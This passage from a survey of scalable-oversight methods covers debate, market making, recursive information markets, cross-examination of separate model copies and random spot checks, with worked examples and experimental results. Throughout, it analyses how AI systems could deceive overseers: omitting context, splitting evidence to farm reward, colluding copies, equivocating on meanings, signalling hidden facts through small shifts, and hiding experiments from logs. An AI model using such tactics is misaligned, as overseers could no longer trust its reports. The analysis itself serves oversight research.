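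The method failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game rewards honesty in theory, models may not learn the honest strategy through ordinary training. They doubt that the models' small size fully explains the failure.

The model's small size may still explain the result. The guarantee for an honest prover applies only if the prover can break a question into sound subclaims and answer them all, and a model with about a billion parameters may not be able to do that for a long story. Guan and Hou also made an important change to the theory's setup by training the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, whereas in the original game it learns only from the prover's gains and losses. The result is a reason for caution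 about training, but it is weak evidence of how the method would work with a capable model.

Lechner and colleagues give a more general version of this warning. Theories of debate usually show that a debater with the right answer has a winning strategy. This doesn't mean the debater can find that strategy, or learn the right answer in the first place. In their model, the debaters don't know exactly what will convince the judge. They face a series of questions, and after each debate they see only the judge's verdict, not the true answer.

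Under these conditions, opposition between debaters can hinder learning. Lechner and colleagues prove that debaters trying to defeat each other can't learn some problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments for what the verdict will teach them. An opponent who only wants to win has no reason to do this, and a debater with the right answer may lose because it hasn't yet found the right argument. The cooperative version assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, which an overseer can't take for granted.

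Lechner and colleagues also study judges who sometimes make mistakes. In ordinary machine learning, if 100 of a very large number of labels are wrong, a good method may make only a little more than 100 extra mistakes. In debate, each wrong verdict can lead to many more. They construct problems that a learner could master after, say, 20 mistakes with a perfect judge. With 100 wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the product of the two numbers, 20 times 100. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in typical problems. But the repairs for obfuscated arguments all end with a person judging a small claim, and most of their guarantees assume that this judgement is correct.

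## AI safety via market making and recursive information markets

In debate, the judge chooses between two cases, whereas market making tries to predict what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes it as a variant of debate, although only one model addresses the judge. In Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, that model earns reward each time it changes the expected verdict, which gives it an incentive to contradict itself.

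### A run of three rounds

Suppose the question is whether a machine works. In each round, the trader sees the market maker's forecast and writes a statement to move it up or down, and the market maker then forecasts again. The judge reads the statements only after the forecast has settled or the rounds have run out, and then gives a final probability that the machine works.

Training adjusts each model to reduce a number called its loss. If pₜ is the forecast in round t and j is the judge's final probability, the market maker's loss for that round is

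−[j ln pₜ + (1 − j) ln(1 − pₜ)]

This is smallest when the forecast equals j. The trader's loss is −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, so the trader does best when the next forecast is as far as possible from the current one. In this run, the judge ends at 0.90:

| Round | Forecast | Trader's statement | Next forecast | Trader's loss | Market maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | The seventh part has a crack | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.44 |
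| 2 | 0.20 | The seventh part is a cover that the machine can run without | 0.85 | −0.65 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.85 | The other nine parts ran for a week without trouble | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.34 |

Even a perfect forecast would have a loss of 0.33, because the judge is not certain. The market maker's worst forecast was 0.20, when it did not predict that the next statement would explain the crack away. With enough training, it should forecast about 0.90 from the start, which leaves the trader nothing to gain. The developer then discards the trader and asks questions of the market maker alone.

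Hubinger got the idea from imagining someone who can both bet on an event and influence it. That person profits from any action that moves the probability far from the current price, so a stable price suggests that no such action is left. Similarly, a stable forecast should already reflect arguments that nobody has made yet.

The method also works for questions with many possible answers. The market maker then assigns a probability to each text the judge might write. Hubinger expects the result to reflect every convincing position, whereas a debate covers only the two positions the debaters choose.

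### Paying a liar to change your mind

Katja Grace had made a similar proposal in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Suppose an expert has a great deal of evidence but may show you only the parts that support one side. It is hard evidence, meaning you can check that each piece is real, but you don't know what is missing. Grace suggests paying the expert every time you change your mind within a fixed period. An expert who stopped while you were still wrong would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change your mind once more.

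Market making needs neither a rival nor a judge who can interpret silence. But an expert with many facts on each side can keep changing the judge's mind by alternating between the sides. According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme was unworkable because a liar who planned ahead would earn the most by splitting information into ever smaller pieces.

Hubinger's trader could do something similar. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and the trader has ten facts for each side, each doubling that side's odds. Suppose also that the market maker has not yet learned to look ahead. If the trader reveals all the facts for one side and then all those for the other, it moves the forecast to 0.999 and back, for a total reward of about 1. If it alternates sides with each fact, it makes 20 moves of about 0.17 each, for a total of 3.3.

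Hubinger therefore requires the trader to be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its reward for the current step. A myopic trader reveals all ten facts on one side at once, because this earns 0.5 immediately, and then gains in the next step by revealing the other ten. Myopia in effect turns one informed party into a series of rivals, each with the same information and an incentive to counter the previous one's evidence.

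Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage. A debater must plan several turns ahead within a debate, but it becomes dangerous if it also plans across debates, for instance by behaving well in training so that it can act differently later. It may be hard to tell whether a debater's planning stops at the end of a debate. A trader doesn't need to plan beyond one step, so any sign of longer planning is a warning. Hubinger proposes looking for such signs with tools that inspect the models' internal workings. The market maker would predict what the judge would conclude from the inspection, and training would penalise a model that failed the inspection.

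Nobody yet knows how to guarantee myopia. Scoring each step separately removes one incentive to plan ahead, but the trained model could still have longer-term aims.

### What the commenters objected to

The commenter who thought market making demands more of the judge than debate gave the example of adding up 1,024 numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. Debaters could settle the total by halving the disputed list ten times, as with the row of switches. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the trader would have to show about 1,000 additions.

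Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the market maker's own forecasts for each half of the list, such as 5,200 and 4,900, and the judge would only have to add them to get 10,100. If the market maker is right about every shorter list, its total for a longer list can't stay wrong, because the trader would gain by showing the correct sum. Lists of one number need no addition, so the market maker could become accurate on short lists first and then on longer ones.

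The commenter objected that this requires the judge to trust forecasts it can't check. Two false forecasts could also support each other. If the market maker believes that 2 + 5 = 8, the trader can use this to argue that 8 − 5 = 2, and then use the second claim to defend the first. A debate shows the whole chain of reasons, so an opponent can point out a short circular argument.

Hubinger thought the judge could in principle insist that every argument rest on simpler questions. The commenter doubted the judge could do this in practice, since many questions outside arithmetic have no obvious simpler version. The doubt seems justified, because a judge who could always break a hard question into reliable smaller ones would already have solved much of the oversight problem.

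In another of the commenter's examples, 700 of 1,000 coins landed heads, but the trader has room to reveal only ten. The judge counts the revealed heads and assumes that half of the other coins are heads, so it starts with an estimate of 500. Each revealed head raises the estimate by 0.5 and each tail lowers it by 0.5. If the trader reveals coins at random, the judge ends at about 502, and even if the trader reveals only heads, the judge ends at 505. A market maker that knows the true number is 700 should still forecast about 502, because its reward depends on predicting the judge.

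A market maker and trader who are both fully informed can therefore leave the judge almost as ignorant as before. The judge could do better by accepting the market maker's total unless the trader disproved it, but the commenter didn't think we could expect judges to find the right strategy for every question.

The commenter also questioned whether training would settle on the truth if the trader had room to reveal every coin. The judge would then end at 700, so the market maker could forecast 700 from the start and the trader would earn nothing. A trader that sometimes withheld coins at random would earn more, because the market maker couldn't predict how many the judge would see. Hubinger answered that this trader would not be myopic, since it would choose its habits for their effect on earlier forecasts. The commenter replied that ordinary training might produce those habits anyway, whereas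 debate is a zero-sum game in which self-play provably converges to an equilibrium. Neither had tested this.

Another objection was that a trader might write something so manipulative that the judge adopts an extreme view and ignores everything after it. The forecast would then settle on that manipulated opinion. The commenter who raised this noted that debate has the same weakness.

Some questions may also take far longer to settle than any in training. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still argue about. If training stopped every discussion after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker would learn to predict what the person thought at that point. Hubinger would instead train until the forecast converged, but couldn't say what the model would do with questions that took longer than any it had seen.

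Hubinger also concedes that false arguments might remain more convincing than true ones even after the judge has heard every reply. Hubinger thinks market making would probably handle this problem better than debate because it isn't limited to two positions, but doesn't hold this view strongly.

### Inspecting information before buying it

Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) addresses this problem with a simulated marketplace called the Information Bazaar. A language model reads the sellers' offers on the buyer's behalf and buys the useful parts. The bazaar then deletes the rejected offers from the model's memory, whereas a person couldn't forget them on demand.

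The sellers in the simulation offered passages from 725 research papers, and the buyers had to answer questions on a limited budget. Buyers gave better answers when their agents could read passages before buying them than when the agents saw only paper and section titles. Larger budgets also improved the answers.

A buyer who inspects an offer can see what the seller is offering but not what the seller has left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) illustrates this with a buyer who must state the probability of an event. If the buyer states x, its score is ln x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. The buyer starts at 0.1. A seller has a claim that would raise this to 0.4, and context missing from the claim that would then lower it to 0.2.

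The value of information is the improvement it brings in the buyer's expected score, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The table compares the two things the seller could offer:

| What the seller shows | Value to the buyer after inspection | Value judged on full information |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31 | 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05 |
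| The claim and its context | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04 | 0.04 |

If payment depends on how valuable the offer seems after inspection, the seller earns seven times as much by leaving out the context. The buyer would have done better to ignore the claim and stay at 0.1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give only the gains when the event happens, ln 4 for the claim alone and ln 2 for full disclosure, but these create the same incentive.

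A more sceptical buyer could avoid this mistake. In the full version of the example, the context can also support the claim, in which case it raises the probability to 0.5 and the seller gains by showing it. A buyer who knew that the seller had seen the context would therefore take silence as a sign that it was damaging, and would settle on 0.2. Grossman's buyers reason the same way when they assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The reasoning fails if the buyer doesn't know that the context exists.

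### Asking the market about its own offers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that the buyer consult the market again before each purchase. When a seller offers the claim, the buyer's agent asks the market whether it is worth buying. A second seller can then offer the missing context. The agent can ask about that offer too, and so on down to a fixed depth.

The simplest approach would be to use each layer of answers only to decide what to buy in the layer above. But information bought for one decision may also matter for another. Suppose a buyer can eat raw beans, boiled beans or rice. Boiled beans are the best choice, rice is less healthy, and raw beans are toxic. The first offers are "beans are toxic" and "rice is unhealthy", and a second-layer offer is "boiling removes the toxin".

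If the agent uses the second-layer offer only to choose between the first two, the buyer never learns about boiling. The agent's best choice is then to buy only the warning about beans, so that the buyer eats rice. Under the recursive inspection protocol, everything the agent buys stays available for later decisions, so the buyer learns that boiling makes the beans safe.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that meets the same conditions. The main condition is that the buyer must pay for any information offered to help with a decision if it uses that information to decide. In hindsight, the buyer may still have paid for advice that only helped it choose among other offers.

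The theorem compares ways of using a given set of offers. It doesn't show that anyone will offer the missing context, or that anyone except the original seller has it. If no one else does, the buyer can query the market repeatedly without getting it.

### Paying for what each statement adds

The second proposal, the marginal-value mechanism, is for training AI models. A developer runs many copies of the same model in sequence, and each copy may add a statement or stay silent. After each statement, the mechanism records what the judge would do if the discussion ended there. Once the judge has heard everything, it estimates how much each statement improved its decision. The copy that made the statement receives this amount minus the cost of producing it.

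In the forecasting example, suppose the first copy gives only the claim and the second adds the context. After hearing both, the judge credits the first with −0.05 and the second with 0.09, if statements are free. The first copy would have earned 0.04 by disclosing everything, so it does best to include the context itself.

Hubinger's method rewards the trader for moving the forecast, so it relies on the market maker to prevent this kind of omission. A naive market maker would move its forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 after the claim and reward the trader with 0.3, compared with 0.1 for full disclosure. A market maker that predicted the context would come out later would move only to 0.2, so the omission would earn nothing extra. The marginal-value mechanism gets the same result by assessing each statement only at the end, and it also works for decisions other than forecasts.

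In the mechanism's equilibrium, the first copy makes a statement that no later copy can profitably answer, and the later copies all stay silent. An answer is unprofitable if another copy could successfully rebut it. Among the statements with no profitable answer, the first copy chooses the one that seems most valuable to the judge on hearing it, which may not be the one that would be most valuable given everything the copy knows.

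The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because the payments don't add up to a constant and a fixed group could collude to maximize their total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that the possibility that another copy will join and expose the collusion will deter it. This threat would not help if the model had an aim of its own that every copy shared.

### When the truth costs too much to defend

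The mechanism can also fail when every copy tries to maximise its own reward. Suppose the judge must choose between two options and initially prefers the wrong one, though the right one is worth 1 more. Fact A favours the right option, fact B seems to refute A, and fact C shows that A was right after all. A and B cost almost nothing to present, but C costs 100.

If one copy presents A, another can earn 1 by presenting B, because the judge will think B corrected a mistake. A third copy would earn 1 by presenting C but would have to pay 100, so it stays silent. The first copy ends up with −1. It would have done better to say nothing, but then the judge makes the wrong choice.

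Every copy knows all three facts, so this failure can occur even when no rival knows more than another. It occurs because B costs less to present than C, the reply to it, and C costs more than the decision is worth. If C cost less than 1, a copy would gain by presenting it, so nobody would profit from presenting B and the first copy could safely present A. Obfuscated arguments cause a similar problem in debate, where a true answer may lose because its defence is too long.

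Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the judge's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right information, but they haven't proved it. Such a limit would be reassuring only when the defence is cheap. In this example, it would allow a loss of up to 100 on a decision worth only 1.

### When suppliers know different things

The marginal-value mechanism assumes that all the copies have identical information, which rules out any information gap between rivals. The equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the mechanism works when a supplier has private facts. The assumption is reasonable for copies with the same weights and documents, but it would be wrong if one copy had spent twelve hours running experiments and later copies couldn't see its logs.

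The forecasting example shows roughly how much a knowledge gap between rival suppliers would matter. Suppose the judge takes statements at face value, and let c be the chance that a later supplier has the missing context and presents it. If the first supplier leaves the context out, it earns 0.31 with probability 1 − c and −0.05 with probability c. If it discloses the context, it earns 0.04. Leaving it out earns more on average whenever c is below about 74%.

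A later supplier who has the missing context only half the time would therefore not be enough to deter the omission. Two such suppliers would be just enough if their knowledge were independent, because at least one would have the context 75% of the time. Two copies that lack the same document would be no better than one. The threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but a rival that is likely enough to have the decisive fact can deter omissions without being fully informed.

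*Evidence Markets* (2026) considers private evidence more directly. Traders in its proposed market can submit evidence, beliefs or both, and the market can settle on either a real event or the submitted evidence. Traders may still withhold some of their private evidence, so the paper derives a limit on how much a trader can affect beliefs about the outcome by submitting evidence selectively.

In Hubinger's version, a gap between the trader and the market maker creates a different problem, because the developer keeps only the market maker after training and can't use the trader's knowledge on new questions. Suppose the trader can read an inspection report that the market maker can't, and half of all reports show that the machine works. During training, the market maker opens at 0.5, and the trader reveals the report and moves the forecast to 0 or 1. Without the trader, the market maker answers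 0.5 for every machine.

If the market maker has the report and the trader doesn't, nobody tells the judge what is in it. The market maker can then earn full reward by predicting a mistaken verdict. Unlike a dealer in a financial market, it loses nothing by knowing less than the trader or by helping to keep the judge uninformed, as long as it can predict the judge's final verdict. A developer could fix both problems by giving the two models the same documents, but only if the developer knows which documents matter.

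### The 2025 experiments

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified form of market making on 16 language models. In each test, one model played both roles. As market maker, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. As trader, it wrote a one-sentence argument to move that probability as far as possible, and was told not to make up information. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

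The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday ethical dilemmas (Scruples), common sense, and two sets of moral judgements from a collection called ETHICS. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the market maker's last answer with that of its first. The table shows the average change in percentage points:

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | Common sense | ETHICS, everyday morality | ETHICS, justice |
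|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The results varied widely between models. Qwen 14B improved by 20.1 points on the justice questions and Llama 70B by 17.0 on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. This explanation fits the Qwen results better than the Llama results, since the largest Llama model gained by far the most on TruthfulQA.

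The experiment leaves out much of Hubinger's proposal. Gho and colleagues gave the models instructions but didn't train them with the two losses. They also didn't include a separate judge whose final belief the market maker had to predict. Holmes had earlier built a small version in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, also without the training steps. These studies show that existing models can play the roles, but they don't show what models would learn from being trained with the proposed incentives.

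Some of the improvement may come from giving a model more chances to reconsider. A fairer comparison would let the same model revise its answer as many times without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, since forecasts of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 would count as settled even though the first and last favour different answers. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but that debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

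The experiments don't test private information, because both roles used the same model and the same question, and neither had a document that the other couldn't see. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and didn't examine how the method would perform with a deceptive trader.

Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the method encourages honesty. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose comparing the score an AI gets for defending the truth with the score it gets for defending a falsehood. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the truthful model's log score is about 0.29 higher. They used this measure to compare debate with consultancy and two simpler methods on 100 school mathematics questions, and debate did best. They list market making as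 an oversight proposal but did not test it.

Researchers could apply the same measure to market making by giving some traders a document that others lack. They could then vary how often a later trader has the missing context and see when traders begin to earn more by disclosing it than by omitting it.

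## Cross-examination of the informed party

An informed party can mislead a judge by leaving something out, and a direct question makes this harder. A seller who never mentions that a machine has a cracked part has not lied. If someone asks whether that part is cracked, the seller has to admit it, lie or visibly avoid the question.

The value of cross-examination depends on who asks the questions and what the witness has already heard. In consultancy and some versions of debate, the judge asks. Judges know what they still find unclear, but they know the least about the subject and may miss the most important question. In court, the opposing side usually asks, and an opponent who knows the subject can choose better questions. By the time they are questioned, though, witnesses may know how the argument is going and can shape their answers to suit it.

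With AI systems, the opponent can instead question a separate copy of the witness that has not seen the later exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can do this with a language model by running several copies or by removing earlier messages from the model's input.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

Barnes and Christiano describe separate copies as their answer to ambiguity. Without them, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement early in a debate and later claim it meant whatever was most convenient.

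For example, the debater who counted five primes up to 10, one too many, could say that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds right, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

The opponent can expose this by asking an earlier copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which number the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the defence. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong. If it says no, the second range contains only one prime. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

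Barnes and colleagues encountered a harder version in a physics debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill, because the air had been pushing water aside too. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. Explaining this switch between meanings within the debate's character limit did not work reliably. Asking an earlier copy of the debater which meaning it intended would settle which half of the argument to attack.

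Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues relied on the players' good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the players went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues also proposed an untested version with teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The questioner's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess wins the debate. A commenter noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning could improve its odds by issuing a challenge and guessing.

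### Ten questions to two copies

Questioning witnesses separately is an old idea. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders say they saw her commit adultery under a tree. Daniel asks each one alone what kind of tree it was, and they give different answers.

Suppose two copies of a debater have no settled meaning for a term and answer yes-or-no questions about it at random. They will agree on one question half the time, and on all of ten questions only once in 1,024 times. But if both follow the same consistent false story, they will agree on every question, however many are asked. Agreement is therefore evidence that the copies share a story, but the story may be false.

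Copies can also agree without having a story. Commenters on Barnes and colleagues' post noted that two dishonest witnesses could answer yes to everything. One suggested reversing the wording at random, so that one witness hears "Is the part made of steel?" and the other hears "Is the part made of something other than steel?" Two witnesses who always say yes would then contradict each other.

Honest copies sometimes disagree too, especially about obscure questions. If each copy gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, there is about a 33% chance that two honest copies will contradict each other at least once in ten questions. A judge who treated every contradiction as proof of lying would reject a third of honest witnesses. Barnes and colleagues' rules increase this risk by letting the questioner ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. At the same error rate, at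 least one of those ten answers will be wrong 18% of the time. The judge should therefore see how many copies gave each answer.

Barnes and colleagues also worry that training might not settle down, because they think the debate game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own). A dishonest debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, which is difficult when the opponent is also a copy. They compare this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where all the players are identical and teammates lose if they choose different moves.

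### Why separate witnesses let a judge check more

Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes according to the resources needed to solve or check them. NP contains problems where a correct "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check quickly. PSPACE contains problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. NEXP contains problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It includes everything in PSPACE and is probably larger.

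Irving and colleagues compared a judge working alone to NP and a judge watching an ideal debate to PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues showed that questioning separate copies of a debater extends this to NEXP. An ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because its transcript must be short enough for the judge to read, so a computer could work out who should win by trying every possible debate one at a time, reusing the same memory.

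To see what separate copies add, imagine a map with 2⁵⁰ regions (about a quadrillion), all described by a short rule. A debater falsely claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In a single conversation, the judge has time to ask about perhaps a few hundred regions. The debater can make up colours as it goes and may avoid a clash among those regions.

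Now suppose that each copy hears only one question, such as "What colour is region 40,312?" If the copies always give the same colour for the same region, their answers together colour the whole map. Since the claim is false, that colouring must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. The opponent names the pair, the judge asks a different copy about each region, and both copies give the same colour. If the copies don't always agree on a region's colour, the opponent can show this by asking several of them about that region. An honest debater with a correct colouring passes both tests.

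The judge has heard only a few answers but caught an error in a colouring too long for anyone to read. Barnes and colleagues make the same kind of argument about a long computation whose intermediate states are too large to show the judge. The opponent asks copies of the informed party for single bits of a state until it finds a wrong step or an answer that changes.

Cross-examination works only if the opponent knows as much as the debater. An opponent without the debater's private information might have to search a quadrillion regions for one bad pair. Even an equally informed opponent may be unable to refute an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore warn that the NEXP result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the judge may use random checks and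 accept a small chance of error.

In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step and the other points to a mistake, so the debaters don't need unlimited computing power. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' basic protocol, the judge's work increases with the memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, which uses separate copies of a debater, the judge's work depends mainly on the length of a single question and grows only slowly with the number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a similar method and counts how many places in the transcript the judge must read. It proves that if an answer depends on all of n facts, this number grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of n.

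Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use copies to produce fair random numbers. When a step depends on human judgement, the debater might estimate a 75% chance of a "yes", and the protocol must draw an answer with that probability. Either side could steer the debate if it chose the random number alone. Instead, each side asks a separate copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. If the copies give 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one copy chose randomly.

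### What questioning misses

The ten-part machine shows which kinds of deception cross-examination can catch. Suppose the seller says that every part passed "a full test", which meant an hour under load for nine parts but only a quick look for the seventh. A rival who has tested nothing can ask separate copies of the seller what a full test involves. If the copies all say an hour under load, the seller can't later claim that a quick look was enough for the seventh part. If the copies disagree, the judge has a reason to open some parts.

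The seller can avoid this trap by telling a simple lie. If every copy remembers the crack and wants the sale, each can say, without planning it together, that the seventh part ran for an hour without trouble. The rival doesn't know enough to contradict them, so the judge's chance of finding the crack stays at one in five, however many copies the rival questions.

Questions are most useful to a rival who lacks the test results but knows something the answers must fit. A fully informed rival wouldn't need to question anybody. Suppose a full test uses two litres of fuel, and the supplier's meter shows that the seller used 19. The copies all answer that the seller completed ten full tests, which would have used 20 litres. Their agreement counts against the seller, although the judge still doesn't know which test was cut short.

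Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose all ten parts work today, but the seller knows that the seventh was welded last month and will fail within a year. The rival asks whether each part works and gets ten honest answers, but nobody thinks to ask about repairs. The rival could add a general question, such as whether the seller knows of anything that would put a buyer off. A seller who says no has lied, and a court or developer can punish the lie if the weld is discovered. But the question will bring out the truth only if the seller thinks discovery is likely enough.

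Questioning can also miss small signals. Holland and colleagues study a debater who shifts its probability estimates slightly to signal something about an unrelated hidden fact. Each shift is too small to lose the debate, but the information can add up over many rounds. They propose letting the cross-examiner look for persistent bias across several rounds, which limits this strategy.

### Whether judges' questions help

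Experiments have mostly tested questions from the judge, with disappointing results. In some debates about a story the judges could not read, Khan and colleagues let human judges comment or ask questions after each round. The judges were no more accurate than in debates without this option. In another test, on 400 story questions, accuracy fell for every model judge when GPT-4-Turbo did the questioning.

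Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and had failed to address a judge's concern in only 5%. This suggests that a judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence but still depends on the debater to find it.

Questions seem to matter more in consultancy, where there is no opponent to bring out the missing evidence. Model judges became more accurate with more rounds, up to six. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions made the judges less inclined to go along with the consultant. However, longer consultancies also gave judges more to read, which could explain some of the improvement.

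Even when judges could ask questions, dishonest consultants often kept the decisive passage hidden. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't easily tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

Other researchers have mostly left out judges' questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that letting judges ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, on problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues left questions out because of Khan and colleagues' result, so their choice isn't independent evidence. None of these tests put questions to separate copies of a debater. The case for questioning separate copies rests on theory and on a few debates between people,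 in which Barnes and colleagues thought the method looked promising.

### Random spot checks

If a witness can lie consistently, the judge needs checks whose results don't depend on what the witness says. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many such checks a person needs before accepting a model's claim. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover and has only a small chance of accepting a false claim.

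In the main example, a model produces a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two places at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and at least one fails, each round has at least a 1 in J chance of exposing the problem, whatever the model says. The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. Answers that only clarify may suggest what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

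If one of a machine's ten parts is bad, each random check misses it 90% of the time. Because the method may pick the same part more than once, it needs 29 checks to reduce the chance of accepting the machine to 5%, so opening all ten parts would be easier. With one bad entry in a list of 1,000, the method needs 2,995 checks, which is also more than checking the whole list. Random checks save work only when a false claim must have many faults, as in the robust arguments that Chen and colleagues study.

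A questioner who notices something suspicious will want to follow it up instead of checking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. If that chance is one half, the ten-part machine needs 59 rounds instead of 29, because only the random checks count toward the guarantee.

People also make mistakes when they check. If the judge misreads one check in twenty, the method now needs 31 checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad machine at 5%. If every misreading of a sound part counts as a failure, a flawless machine will pass all 31 only about 20% of the time. So a developer can't make a review safer just by making it longer.

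Splitting a large task into small checks can still help if each check is easier to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication is exact, but they assume a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer. Five easier random checks, each of which would catch a wrong answer at least half the time if done perfectly, lower that limit to 3.3%. A correct answer passes all five at least 91.1% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure in people.

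In simulations, one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the other model was told to defend wrong answers, and the questioner rejected most of them. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a human would carry out the checks.

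The guarantee also depends on a complete list and on records that the witness can't change. If the seller writes the list of parts, it may leave one out. A hidden weld would pass every check if "has not been repaired" was missing from the list. If the only records are the seller's own test reports, a random check compares one of the seller's statements with another.

### Access to the witness's sources

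Pre-trial disclosure for AI systems would close the gap more directly by giving the questioner the witness's files. For the researcher model in the sealed data centre, a program outside the model's control would have to log its commands and their results. Otherwise, the model could hide experiments by leaving them out of the log.

As in court, disclosure may give the questioner more files than it can read or understand. A few records can still be useful if the witness doesn't know which ones the questioner has.

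Suppose the rival has reliable test records for three of the ten parts, chosen at random, and asks a separate copy of the seller about every part before revealing which three. The seller gains 1 point if it lies about the seventh part undetected, loses 3 if the records expose the lie, and scores 0 if it admits the crack. A lie has a 70% chance of going undetected, so lying scores an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, which is worse than telling the truth. The rival has deterred the lie with less than a third of the seller's information. If the seller can guess which records the rival holds, it can lie safely about the other seven parts.
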